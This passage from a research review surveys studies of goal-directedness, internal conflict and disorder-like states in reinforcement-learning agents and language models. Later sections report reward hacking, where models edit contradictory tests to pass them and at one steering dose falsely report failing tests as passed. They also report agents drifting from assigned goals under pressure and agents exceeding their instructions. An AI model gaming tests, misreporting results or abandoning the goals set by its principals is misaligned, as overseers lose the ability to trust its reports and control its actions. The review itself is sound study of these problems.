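Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate text mazes. A probe applied to the model's activity before it began to reason identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. On average, it placed the goal within two squares of its true position, even in the largest mazes. A second probe, used to detect plans, predicted the model's next move 66% of the time from activity recorded after reasoning. It could recover the next five moves only from activity recorded before reasoning, and it did so 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

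The decoded maps also help explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the map the probe recovered. So the model may often have been heading for the goal using an imprecise map of the maze.

Arghal and colleagues had less success showing that these representations cause the model's moves. They replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's actions only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, either at the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Edits to a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had worked, had no effect. Replacing every layer's activity at the description of the maze is almost the same as giving the model a different description, so it does little to locate a subsystem.

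One result does suggest competing tendencies. When a maze contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the instruction to reach the goal.

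Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, reports much larger effects, but from changes to the prompt. Many language agents keep written records of their reasons, memories and prohibitions. When Jia removed only the record that determined the right action, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 99.8% to 3.7%. Two other models scored 100% when shown only the decisive record, but this is less impressive because the record contained a code for the correct action.

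Jia says that "causal" here refers to changes in the prompt, not to a mechanism inside the model. The separable parts in this experiment are pieces of text that designers put in the prompt, but they could still fall out of balance. For example, when Jia supplied a decisive record from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it 96% of the time.

### Are goals in one place?

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes code. They gave it prompts that each listed two to four small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They searched the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing, and found 122 whose combined output specified the next task. When they transplanted this output into an unfinished program in another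 language, the model wrote code for the same task in up to 96% of cases.

The model still usually did the next task when only these 122 heads had access to its description and about 93% of the heads in the upper layers did not. But it also did nearly as well as before when Sen Sharma and colleagues cut off the 122 heads' access and left the others alone. Performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250 heads. The goal is concentrated enough to find, but other heads can serve as backups, so a researcher who cut off only the original 122 might wrongly conclude that those heads did nothing.

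The model also doesn't seem to store its goal. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the task list, compares it with the code written so far, and works out what remains. When they changed what the 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to a different task about 94% of the time. Changing the signal that seems to represent progress had the predicted effect 57% of the time, compared with 3% when they made the same change to random heads. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal has to be one state that lasts until the job is done.

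If the trading agents work like this, Qwen3-235B may not have kept an emissions goal from one step to the next. It would have worked out what to do at each step from a transcript that included 32 steps of low-emission trading. That would fit the earlier evidence that such agents partly copy their own past behaviour. However, results from coding tasks listed in a prompt can't establish how a model represents a goal that comes from its training.

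Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, make the boldest claim about subsystems. They trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be right before the model began writing it. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call "value neurons". They then set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about mathematics.

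| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in that layer had almost no effect on the MATH500 score. Across the four layers that Xu and colleagues tested this way, zeroing the value neurons reduced the average score to 20%.

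This result fits the silencing test, since one function was damaged and another spared, but the damaged function may be the wrong one. A system that estimates the chance of success should affect how confident a model is, or when it gives up and tries another method. It is not obvious why losing it would make the model so much worse at mathematics. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, and note that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activity. Removing those high-activity neurons could do general damage that shows up in long calculations but not in short factual answers.

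### One policy or several parts?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the agents have subsystems, on the grounds that a trained network is a single policy whose behaviour varies with its input. "The cheese-seeking part" may be just an observer's name for what the network does when the cheese is near. This objection goes further than Demski and Garrabrant's caution about treating parts as separate agents, because it denies that there are any parts.

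Researchers can certainly measure goal pursuit without mentioning parts. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skills are good enough for 19 cm, and it builds 18 cm. Its score is 0.75, because it gained 3 of the 4 cm that its skills could have added to the random result. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks fewer times than they did when measuring was the whole task. A low score doesn't show that a model has a weak goal-directed system, because the score would be the same whether the model had one system or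 ten.

The sceptic's view fits the maze network's dependence on distance, the backup heads in the coding model and the failure of single-layer edits in GPT-OSS-20B. The best evidence against it comes from experiments that kept the input the same and changed only the network's internal activity. In the Sokoban levels, adding the internal pattern of a plan to take the long path made the agent take it, even though the short path was still open and visible. If "plan" were only an observer's word for a pattern in the agent's moves, we would have no reason to expect this result.

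The sceptic can reply that these edits imitate a different input. Marking squares as "never" could work like building a wall across them, and changing what the coding model's heads read is much like changing its instructions. An edit that altered only the strength of a goal would be harder to explain this way. If such an edit worked, the maze network would go to the corner more often when it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, but would still go to the cheese when the way to the corner was blocked. The most direct attempt at such an edit was adding the cheese pattern, which had no effect.

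## What happens when imbalance is induced in reinforcement-learning agents?

Researchers can also study imbalance by inducing it. They can disturb an agent's rewards, network or early experience, then compare the agent with a copy that was trained normally. This makes the cause of a fault much easier to establish than in a patient. But they still have to distinguish behaviour the agent learned from behaviour the disturbance made inevitable.

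### Seven disorders, one agent

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, produced seven disorder-like states in one kind of actor-critic agent that moves around a small grid. The critic receives six extra numbers, called appraisals, that summarise the agent's situation. One of them, coping potential, is the share of known threats outside the agent's view.

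Prasad induced each state with a single change. He lowered the discount factor for impulsivity and added one term to the reward for each of the other six. He chose the main measure of each symptom in advance and tested each change at four strengths, or doses. The study took 1,375 training runs, with ten random seeds (different random starting points) per dose for most states and 30 for anxiety.

| State | What Prasad changed | Measure | Ordinary agent | Strongest dose | After removing the change |
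|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty when threats are in view | Choice of a risky but valuable goal | 73% | 0% | 20% |
| Mania | Penalty when threats are out of view | Deaths in lava | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Depression | Cost for each step forward | Share of actions that are steps forward | 81% | 0% | 20% |
| Impulsivity | Lower discount factor | Choice of a small, near reward | 46% | 94% | Never chose the far reward |
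| Addiction | Bonus for each step on a "drug" tile | Time on the tile | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Post-traumatic stress (PTSD) | Shock on a tile on the short route | Distance from the tile | 2.2 | 5.8 | Used the short route 20% of the time |

In the anxiety test, a corridor lined with lava leads to the valuable goal, and an open path of the same length leads to a goal worth 15% as much. Agents chose the risky goal 43%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the time at penalty doses of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, respectively. The smallest dose may have had no effect, because agents with the appraisals but no penalty chose the risky goal 53% of the time, and the 10-point difference is within the margin of error.

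At the two highest doses, avoidance is probably just the behaviour that maximises reward. Suppose the valuable goal gives a reward of 1, the safe one gives 0.15, and crossing the corridor takes ten steps with every threat in view. A penalty of 0.1 per step then cancels the whole reward. A penalty of 0.03 leaves 0.7, still much more than 0.15, yet agents with that penalty usually chose the safe goal. They may have settled on the safe goal early in training, before they could cross the corridor reliably, and then had too little experience of it to switch.

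Addiction had more of a threshold. Bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02 per step on the drug tile had almost no effect, with agents spending 2% and 0% of their time there. They spent 50% of their time there with a bonus of 0.05 and 76% with a bonus of 0.1.

Prasad compared these agents with four controls: an ordinary agent, one whose critic received random numbers instead of appraisals, one with a bonus for novelty, and one with the appraisals but no added term. He reports that none reproduced a disorder. However, the novelty-seeking agent entered the lava so often while exploring that it reached the goal in only 6% of episodes in one environment, and this behavior is hard to distinguish from mania. Avoidance almost disappeared in a more convincing control, which kept the size of the anxiety penalty but shuffled the appraisals so that the penalty no longer depended on what the agent could see.

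Prasad's first model of checking failed because penalising the agent for being uncertain about its next action made it more decisive, so it checked less. He then tried a fixed bonus for every return to a checkpoint. A small bonus had no effect, and a large one made agents keep returning and never finish the task. In the version that worked, each return earned half the bonus of the one before, so with a base bonus of 0.4 the total could never exceed 0.8. This produces a graded amount of checking, but only by rewarding the agent for it, and John receives no such reward.

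### Why some states outlast their cause

Prasad then removed the added term from the most severely affected agents and kept training them, with five runs for each state. Mania, checking and addiction disappeared. Anxiety and PTSD mostly remained, with an average recovery of 20%, which is what one full recovery in five runs would give. Depression improved a little, and impulsivity didn't improve.

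The difference seems to depend on what the agent continues to experience. An addicted agent that returns to its tile no longer receives the bonus, so the value it assigns to the tile falls. An anxious agent avoids the corridor, as the worrier avoids parties, and so never learns that the penalty has gone.

Offering agents a reward for reaching the feared route didn't help, because they never went there to collect it. Graded exposure, in which Prasad penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero, did help. Back in the original environment, the anxious agents chose the risky goal 93% of the time, and the agents with PTSD took the short route 90% of the time. Since ordinary agents chose the risky goal only 73% of the time, the treatment may have trained a preference for the corridor as well as removing the avoidance. Prasad didn't test exposure for depression or impulsivity.

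Prasad describes the lasting avoidance as a self-reinforcing habit. It resembles a habit because it continues after the outcome has changed, but a competent planner with an outdated map would also avoid the corridor. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the agent the new information without making it walk down the corridor, as in a devaluation test.

### Is a changed reward an imbalance?

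Probably none of this counts as imbalance between subsystems. Each agent has one policy, which may do very well on the agent's reward while the added term is in place. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, then with Prasad's usual discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 per step is worth about 3.2 over 100 steps. Staying on the drug tile is therefore the right solution to the problem he set, and in Schulz and Dayan's terms the agent is solving the wrong problem.

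The addicted agent also differs from Redish's model, on which Prasad based it. The prediction error in Redish's model never reaches zero, but Prasad's bonus is an ordinary reward, so the tile's value should level off once the critic has learned it. The fault began in the reward signal, outside the agent, and as far as Prasad's results show, the agent has no separate drug-seeking part that an experimenter could silence.

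In a three-dimensional environment, the depression and addiction terms had similar effects on a standard image-processing network with no appraisals. Prasad concludes that the states depend on the reward structure and not on one design. That makes them more general, but also less likely to come from an imbalance between subsystems. The anxiety effect did not carry over, because even the untreated agent always avoided the threat.

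### When conflict helps

An agent with a separate learner for each of its needs is a better test case for imbalance. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes one that had to keep four internal quantities, comparable to food and water levels, near a target of 5. Each quantity ran down steadily, and the agent could restore it only by moving to the part of a grid where the matching resource was plentiful.

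The agent had four learners, each rewarded only for its own need. To choose a move, it added up the values the learners gave to each direction. Suppose the food learner values north at 0.9 and south at 0.1, while the water learner values them at 0.2 and 0.6. The agent goes north, because north totals 1.1 and south totals 0.7. As water runs low, the water learner's value for south might rise to 1.2. South then totals 1.3, so the agent goes south.

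Dulberg and colleagues compared this agent with one that had about the same number of adjustable connections but a single learner, which received a combined reward for all four needs. The single learner did better with a long initial period of partly random moves, which it needed to discover what the grid contained. The agent with four learners needed almost no random moves to do at least as well as the best single learners.

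The explanation is that when one learner pursues its own need, the others explore as a side effect. When the food learner wins, the water learner also gets data from places it would not have steered the agent toward, so the internal conflict is useful here. If this explanation is right, silencing some of the learners should make the agent explore less.

The agent with four learners also handled a sudden change better. Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one quantity at 20. The single learner then lost control of the other three quantities and did not clearly recover, while the agent with four learners kept them steady.

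Part of this difference may come from the reward formula and not from the number of learners. The single learner's reward is the fall in

D = √(Σ dᵢ⁴)

where dᵢ is the distance of quantity i from its target. If one quantity is off by 1 and the rest are on target, correcting it earns a reward of 1. If another quantity is stuck 15 away from its target, the same correction earns √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. A separate learner for that quantity would still earn 1. A fairer test would give the single learner a combined reward that simply adds up the four separate ones.

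The longer follow-up study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found similar advantages in various environments. The modular agents also coped better as the number of conflicting needs grew. Conflict is therefore not a fault in itself, so a test for harmful conflict has to show that the agent would do better without it.

### Damage to the whole network

Faults that affect a whole network can also look like a disturbed balance. Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, modelled the loss of connections between neurons observed in depression. They made every connection in an agent's network weaken continually in proportion to its strength.

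The agent had to cross a room to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, and could collect smaller rewards on the way. Healthy agents collected almost two of these rewards per episode. Agents with weakened connections still reached the goal every time but collected about one. They valued every option less and slightly preferred to skip a small reward that was worth a detour. Their reluctance to approach the hazard also began further away from it.

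More surprisingly, the value they placed on the goal fell more steeply with distance, even though Chalmers and colleagues had given both groups the same discount factor. Someone who fitted a standard model to these agents' choices might therefore wrongly attribute them to a difference in the discount factor. Prasad's impulsive agents also undervalue distant rewards, but for a different reason.

Chalmers and colleagues think the weakened network lacks the capacity for anything beyond a basic strategy. In a simpler room with only the main goal, the agents with weakened connections did slightly better than the healthy ones. When the weakening stopped in the full task, their performance dropped, then recovered as they relearned the task.

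The team also simulated four rival explanations of depression: a weaker prediction-error signal, faster learning from bad experiences, steeper discounting and more exploration. None produced all four expected symptoms. But a later audit of such studies pointed out that counting symptoms afterwards is a weak way to choose between theories. Deleting connections at random didn't produce the full range of symptoms either, so the results may depend on this particular way of weakening a network rather than on lost connections in general.

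An agent can also lose the ability to learn from new evidence. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They updated one agent's network 100,000 times on its first 100 pieces of experience before normal training began. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more pieces of experience.

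In a second experiment, the agent made nine updates after every step and performed badly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored experience to an untrained copy of the same agent, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. So the failing agent had gathered the experience it needed but could not learn from it. Periodically resetting some or all of the network while keeping the stored experience raised the typical score of this type of agent from 501 to 656 across a range of movement tasks.

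Nikishin and colleagues blame overfitting, in which an agent learns the details of early examples so closely that its later learning suffers. The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have since turned to causes they can measure directly, such as artificial neurons that have stopped responding and connection strengths that have grown too large.

These agents and Prasad's anxious ones both persist with poor behaviour, but the stored-experience test should distinguish them. A fresh network succeeds when trained on the failing robot's experience, but one trained on an anxious agent's recent experience would probably also avoid the corridor, since that experience includes almost nothing about the corridor. Neither failure requires one subsystem to overrule another.

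### Helplessness and control

Learned helplessness is an animal example in which the balance between brain systems does seem to matter. In 1967 Seligman and Maier put pairs of dogs in harnesses and gave both dogs in each pair the same electric shocks. One dog could end each shock for both of them by pressing a panel with its head. Its partner's panel did nothing. A day later, each dog could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to escape as well as dogs that had not been shocked before, but most of their partners did not learn to escape.

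Seligman and Maier originally thought that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. In *From helplessness to controllability* (2023), Baratta, Seligman and Maier describe nearly the opposite view, in which passivity is unlearned and animals instead learn that they have control. Prolonged shock produces passivity by strongly activating the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem that contains serotonin neurons. When an animal can end the shocks, it detects that it has control, and circuits in its prefrontal cortex then dampen the brainstem response.

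Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the original experiment. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how Amat and colleagues distinguished between them in 2005 by temporarily silencing the ventral medial prefrontal cortex of rats while they turned a wheel to end shocks. If helplessness comes from learning that actions are useless, these rats should not have become passive later, because their actions worked. If control protects animals through the prefrontal cortex, they should have become passive.

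The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a new escape task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. This supports the second explanation. The evidence in people is less direct. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025), a review, links a sense of control to more activity in this part of the cortex and less in the dorsal raphe nucleus, but the link doesn't show which causes which.

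### The same rewards with and without control

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Marc-André Schulz, 2026; not the Eric Schulz who wrote with Dayan) adapts the paired-dog design to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Unlike two dogs, two copies of a model can start out identical.

In the first experiment, each copy played a game in which it gave two answers, each either A or B. One copy in each pair usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, and rarely for anything else. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new game with different answer symbols. The copies whose answers had affected their rewards improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward after costs.

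Schulz added a third, reference group to find out whether having control had helped one copy or lacking it had harmed the other. The copies in this group did no reward learning but received the same extra practice on a separate game as the other copies. He compared all three groups on eight more starting versions of the model.

| Comparison | Average difference in improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
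| With control minus reference | 3.81 points | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Without control minus reference | 0.56 points | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The copies without control learned about as fast as the reference copies, so lack of control did little damage and nearly all the difference is a benefit of control. The result for the dogs was somewhat different, because those without control did worse than dogs that had never had shocks. The language model has no stress response for control to dampen, so the resemblance to the revised theory of helplessness is limited.

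The copies with control had also practised different answers from their twins, giving the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for the twins. Other copies that Schulz trained on those same answers, without the individual rewards, gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, which is most of the 3.81. Practice alone could therefore explain much of the first result.

The second experiment removed this difference. In each of 16 pairs, both copies trained on the same answers, which Schulz had fixed in advance, and received two rewards for every eight plays. One copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's fell on plays chosen without regard to the answers. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

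"Control" here means only that the rewards depended on the copy's answers. Schulz had fixed every answer, so the copy made no choices. The benefit could even come simply from consistency, because consistent rewards keep pushing the network in one direction while random ones push it in many. Schulz leaves this open. The evidence that control helps comes mainly from the reference copies in the first experiment, so the larger gap in the second could include some harm from random rewards.

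Schulz built a simplified mathematical model of each copy in the first experiment, describing its starting answers and how a training step would change them. Swapping the part that described the effect of training between twins reversed the predicted advantage, while the starting answers alone gave almost none. This suggests that the advantage lies in a difference in how the copies respond to training, which a test of their current answers could miss.

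### What the experimenters built in

Prasad recognises that penalising threats will obviously produce avoidance, so he treats the dose-response results as a check that each change works and puts more weight on effects he didn't write into the reward. One is that anxiety and mania appear as opposites on a map of behaviour. But some opposition is expected, because the two states come from opposite penalties on the same appraisal, and his coordinates don't show a mirror image. Severe anxiety lies at 0 for approaching reward and +1 for avoiding threat, while severe mania lies at +1 for approach and −0.2 for avoidance.

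Combining two states gave a less predictable result. Mania alone led to death in 70% to 82% of episodes at the higher doses, but adding impulsivity reduced this to zero. Reaching the lava takes several steps, and an agent that heavily discounts the future doesn't plan that far ahead. Prasad predicts that impulsivity should also make manic risk-taking less deadly in people. That prediction seems hasty, because the result depends on how far away the lava is, and many dangerous human acts take only a moment.

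Anxious agents' failure to recover is a better example of a learned effect. Prasad built in the original penalty, but the avoidance continued after the penalty ended because of experiences the agents no longer had. Similarly, Chalmers and colleagues built in weaker connections but not steeper discounting, and Schulz chose which answers earned rewards but not how fast the copies would learn a different task. These are discoveries about learning, but none of the three experiments changed the relative influence of two known parts.

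Researchers could run that experiment on the agent with four learners. In the earlier example, the agent went south when its water was low because south scored 1.3 and north scored 1.1. If an experimenter multiplied all the food learner's values by five, north would score 4.7 and south 1.7, and the agent would keep heading for food while its water ran down. Both learners would still value their own needs correctly, so only their relative influence would be wrong. Restoring the original weight should correct the agent's behaviour at once, without retraining.

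## Do language models show internal conflict or domination by one goal?

Researchers have to infer possible causes from a language model's odd behaviour or from patterns in its internal activity, because the model has no labelled parts, like a food learner and a water learner, whose influence an experimenter can turn up or down. The best candidate for internal conflict comes from the training records of a commercial model.

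### Working out 24 and writing 48

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new Claude model, describing at length how the model behaved in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reproduces the model's work on a problem about the area of a triangle. The model correctly works out an area of 24 cm², then writes that the answer is 48. It repeatedly corrects itself and writes 48 again. At one point it writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later that a demon must have possessed it, before giving 48 as its final answer.

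Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing". It often happened on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong, and in this case training had rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a feature, a pattern of internal activity associated with one idea. This feature promoted writing "48" and was already active in the problem statement.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, broadens the explanation. Some of the thrashing involved variable names in code, so Anthropic now suspects that any memorised sequence can cause it, not just a memorised answer. It estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of this model's training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly one transcript in 3,000 for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovered, but sometimes it gave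 up and returned something like an empty list. Anthropic describes the apparent mood of a later model, Claude Opus 5, as neutral to mildly positive in training, but such a general description could easily miss something this rare.

Thrashing could come from two competing processes. One calculates the answer, 24, and the other is a memorised cue-response link from the problem to "48", like the habit that makes people write last year's date in January. Suppose the calculation adds 3 units of support for writing 24, and the memorised link adds 4 for writing 48. By the softmax rule, with β at 1, the model writes 48 on 73% of attempts. Silencing the link would cut this to 5%, and silencing the calculation would raise it to 98%. Either change would nearly end the thrashing, as the definition of internal conflict requires.

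Alternatively, the model may have only one way of producing answers, and bad training may have spoiled it for this problem. The complaints would then be accurate commentary on text the model has already written, not a sign of a second process. If so, an edit that weakened the push towards 48 should also make the model worse at working through similar problems.

The tracing favours two processes, because the "48" feature was active before the model started working through the problem, and its working was still correct. But this is one transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report silencing the feature. If there are two processes, the fault looks more like a corrupted value than a low w, because a model with too little goal-directed control in general should thrash on far more than one problem in several thousand.

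The emotion-related features are harder to interpret. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress. Anthropic estimates that the panic and anxiety feature was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, roughly 15 times the implied rate of thrashing. A frustration feature was active when the model got stuck on an integral but didn't thrash.

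Anthropic averaged its measurements of emotion concepts in Mythos Preview over 40 cases of thrashing. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first wrote the wrong word, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Calm" and "content" did the reverse. This timing suggests that the changes were more a reaction to the error than a cause of it. The measurements may also partly reflect the angry tone of what the model was writing.

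### Failure, desperation and cheating

These emotion measurements may be more informative when a model keeps failing. In one case, Mythos Preview made 847 attempts to use a tool that returned no output, trying increasingly exotic workarounds, while its activity for "desperate" rose gradually. In another, Anthropic asked it to prove an inequality that can't be proved. That activity rose as the attempts failed, then dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial case.

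The 847 attempts look like the behavior of an agent that underestimates the effort control requires, so one more try always seems worthwhile. An agent with no imbalance would also learn to behave this way if training rewards success and barely penalizes effort.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a state of this kind causes reward hacking, or getting a high score by defeating the purpose of the task. Models were given programming jobs with contradictory tests, which they could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. The instructions forbade cheating.

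To find the state, they had each model write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and didn't name any emotions. They took the difference in the model's average activity between the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call "task badness". When they told a model how many times its fix had failed, its activity along this direction rose with the number of failures, up to about ten. It didn't rise with the number of seconds the test had taken, which was in the same message.

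In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, and fell afterwards. No particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then steered the model by subtracting various directions from its activity on a task where it normally cheated 97% of the time.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
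|---|---|
| Random | No change from 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |

Adding task badness on a second task raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These edits come closer than the maze experiments did to changing the strength of a tendency without changing what the model knows. At the dose in the table, the model still recognised that the tests were contradictory but kept submitting honest fixes. At twice that dose, it never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

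The model may have separate tendencies to pass the tests and to obey the rules, and repeated failure may shift the balance between them. This would resemble Dorfman and Gershman's model, in which the balance depends on how much control the agent seems to have. But a single planner could produce the same behavior. Suppose an honest pass is worth 1 and a pass by cheating is worth 0.3. The planner should then cheat once it puts its chance of honest success below 30%, and steering might raise that estimate. The false reports of success at the higher dose fit this explanation. The behavior at the moderate dose fits it less well, because the model kept describing the tests as impossible while acting as if another fix might work.

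Natural changes in task badness probably explain only part of the cheating, because the steering doses were about ten times larger than the rise before a typical cheat. The results also vary between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it had no clear effect, and task badness was just as high in runs that failed honestly. In Gemma-4-31B, steering worked in both directions on the programming task but made no difference on an office task with unclear instructions about whether copying a competitor's work was allowed.

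*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that using directions built to capture reward hacking itself, rather than emotion, also reduced the behaviour, even on 400 questions unrelated to programming. Steering a model towards one of these directions while it wrote short stories made it less honest.

### Which goal wins in the trading simulation

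Dominance is easier to look for when an experimenter has chosen both goals. In one version of the trading simulation, Arike and colleagues told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. They then sent it news stories and emails that favoured the other goal, but never ordered it to switch. Their drift score is the share of its budget that an agent under no pressure invests in line with its assigned goal, minus the share that an agent under pressure does. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

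Over 30 trading quarters, the four agents that Arike and colleagues told to maximise profit had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93. When the assigned goal was to reduce emissions, the scores were only 0.25 to 0.37. The agents therefore drifted more from profit to low emissions than the reverse, but they drifted in both directions. The difference may come from the models' preferences or from the wording of the messages that pushed them towards the other goal. These messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions stressed that the agent had only one goal, so the influence of each goal depended partly on the instructions.

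Agents had more trouble returning to an emissions goal after pursuing profit for a while. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes kept a few old stocks. Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, so the length of the transcript was not the main cause.

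GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also each continued a profit phase that the other had started. GPT-4o mini drifted less after taking over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases drifted for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the models remained. Still, if the drift came from a goal that had taken hold inside one model, it shouldn't pass to another along with the transcript.

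The behaviour matches a low w, but here too the models may just have been copying earlier actions in the transcript. All four models are now old, and Arike and colleagues warned that the simulation was already too easy to be useful for comparing more capable models. According to ABC News, OpenAI suggested in October 2026 that harmless "over-persistence" might explain two cases of its agents exceeding their instructions, but it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that had misunderstood what it was allowed to do might have behaved the same way.

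### Betting after a loss

Gambling gives a clearer test of whether one goal dominates, because an agent that knows the odds are against it can protect its money by stopping. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so players lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. Every bet was $10 in some games, while in others the model chose a bet between $5 and $100 each round. The models could stop at any time.

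Depending on the model, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy with fixed bets, and 5% to 72% with free bets. After a single loss, models with free bets increased the share of their money they staked by 58%. For example, a player who bet $10 out of $100 and lost would bet about $14 next. The share also rose by about 10% with fixed bets, but only because $10 is a larger part of $90 than of $100.

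The prompts complicate the result. Lee and colleagues switched five elements on and off to make 32 versions, and half of these included a hint that the machine had hidden patterns. A player who believes the hint has some reason to keep playing and learn from each loss. Half the versions also left out the information about probabilities. In a control experiment with the same maximum bet for free and fixed betting, free betting still led to more bankruptcies in three models, but every prompt included the hint. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with all 32 versions for one of these models, GPT-4o-mini. At maximum bets of $30 or more, it went bankrupt in 15% to 18% of games with free bets and in at most 5% with fixed bets.

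The hint can't explain everything. Lee and colleagues ran a separate investment game without it, in which every gamble lost money on average. Asking the models to set their own profit goals raised bankruptcy from about 19% to 36%. It also made them more likely to choose the riskiest gamble, even though that gamble lost as much on average as the safest one. Models that had set a goal often raised it during play.

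In another experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when it had to bet $70 each time, in 5% when it chose one bet at the start and kept to it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from choosing a new bet after a loss. However, a player who loses $70 has $30 left and may be unable to place the same bet again, so part of the gap could come from how long each kind of game can last.

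The closest match among the faults is an inflated expectation of reward. Redish's account of a drug value that keeps growing doesn't fit, because these language models don't learn between rounds in the way his formula requires. Instructing the models to maximise expected value reduced the gap between free and fixed betting, which suggests that many bad bets came from how they understood the task. The models may also have been continuing the familiar story of a gambler chasing losses. Showing them an example of a player who kept raising the stakes made little difference, but that doesn't rule out an influence from their training text.

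Lee and colleagues also measured how the internal activity of two of the models differed, on average, between rounds with unusually large bets and rounds with unusually small ones. Adding this difference made the models bet more, and removing it lowered the average share they staked by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 5.2 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Adding a different pattern of activity, which predicted how aggressively a model would bet, had no effect on the bets. So bet size has an internal cause that researchers can adjust, but this doesn't show that a gambling part of the model is overruling a more careful one.

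### Symptoms that sustain each other

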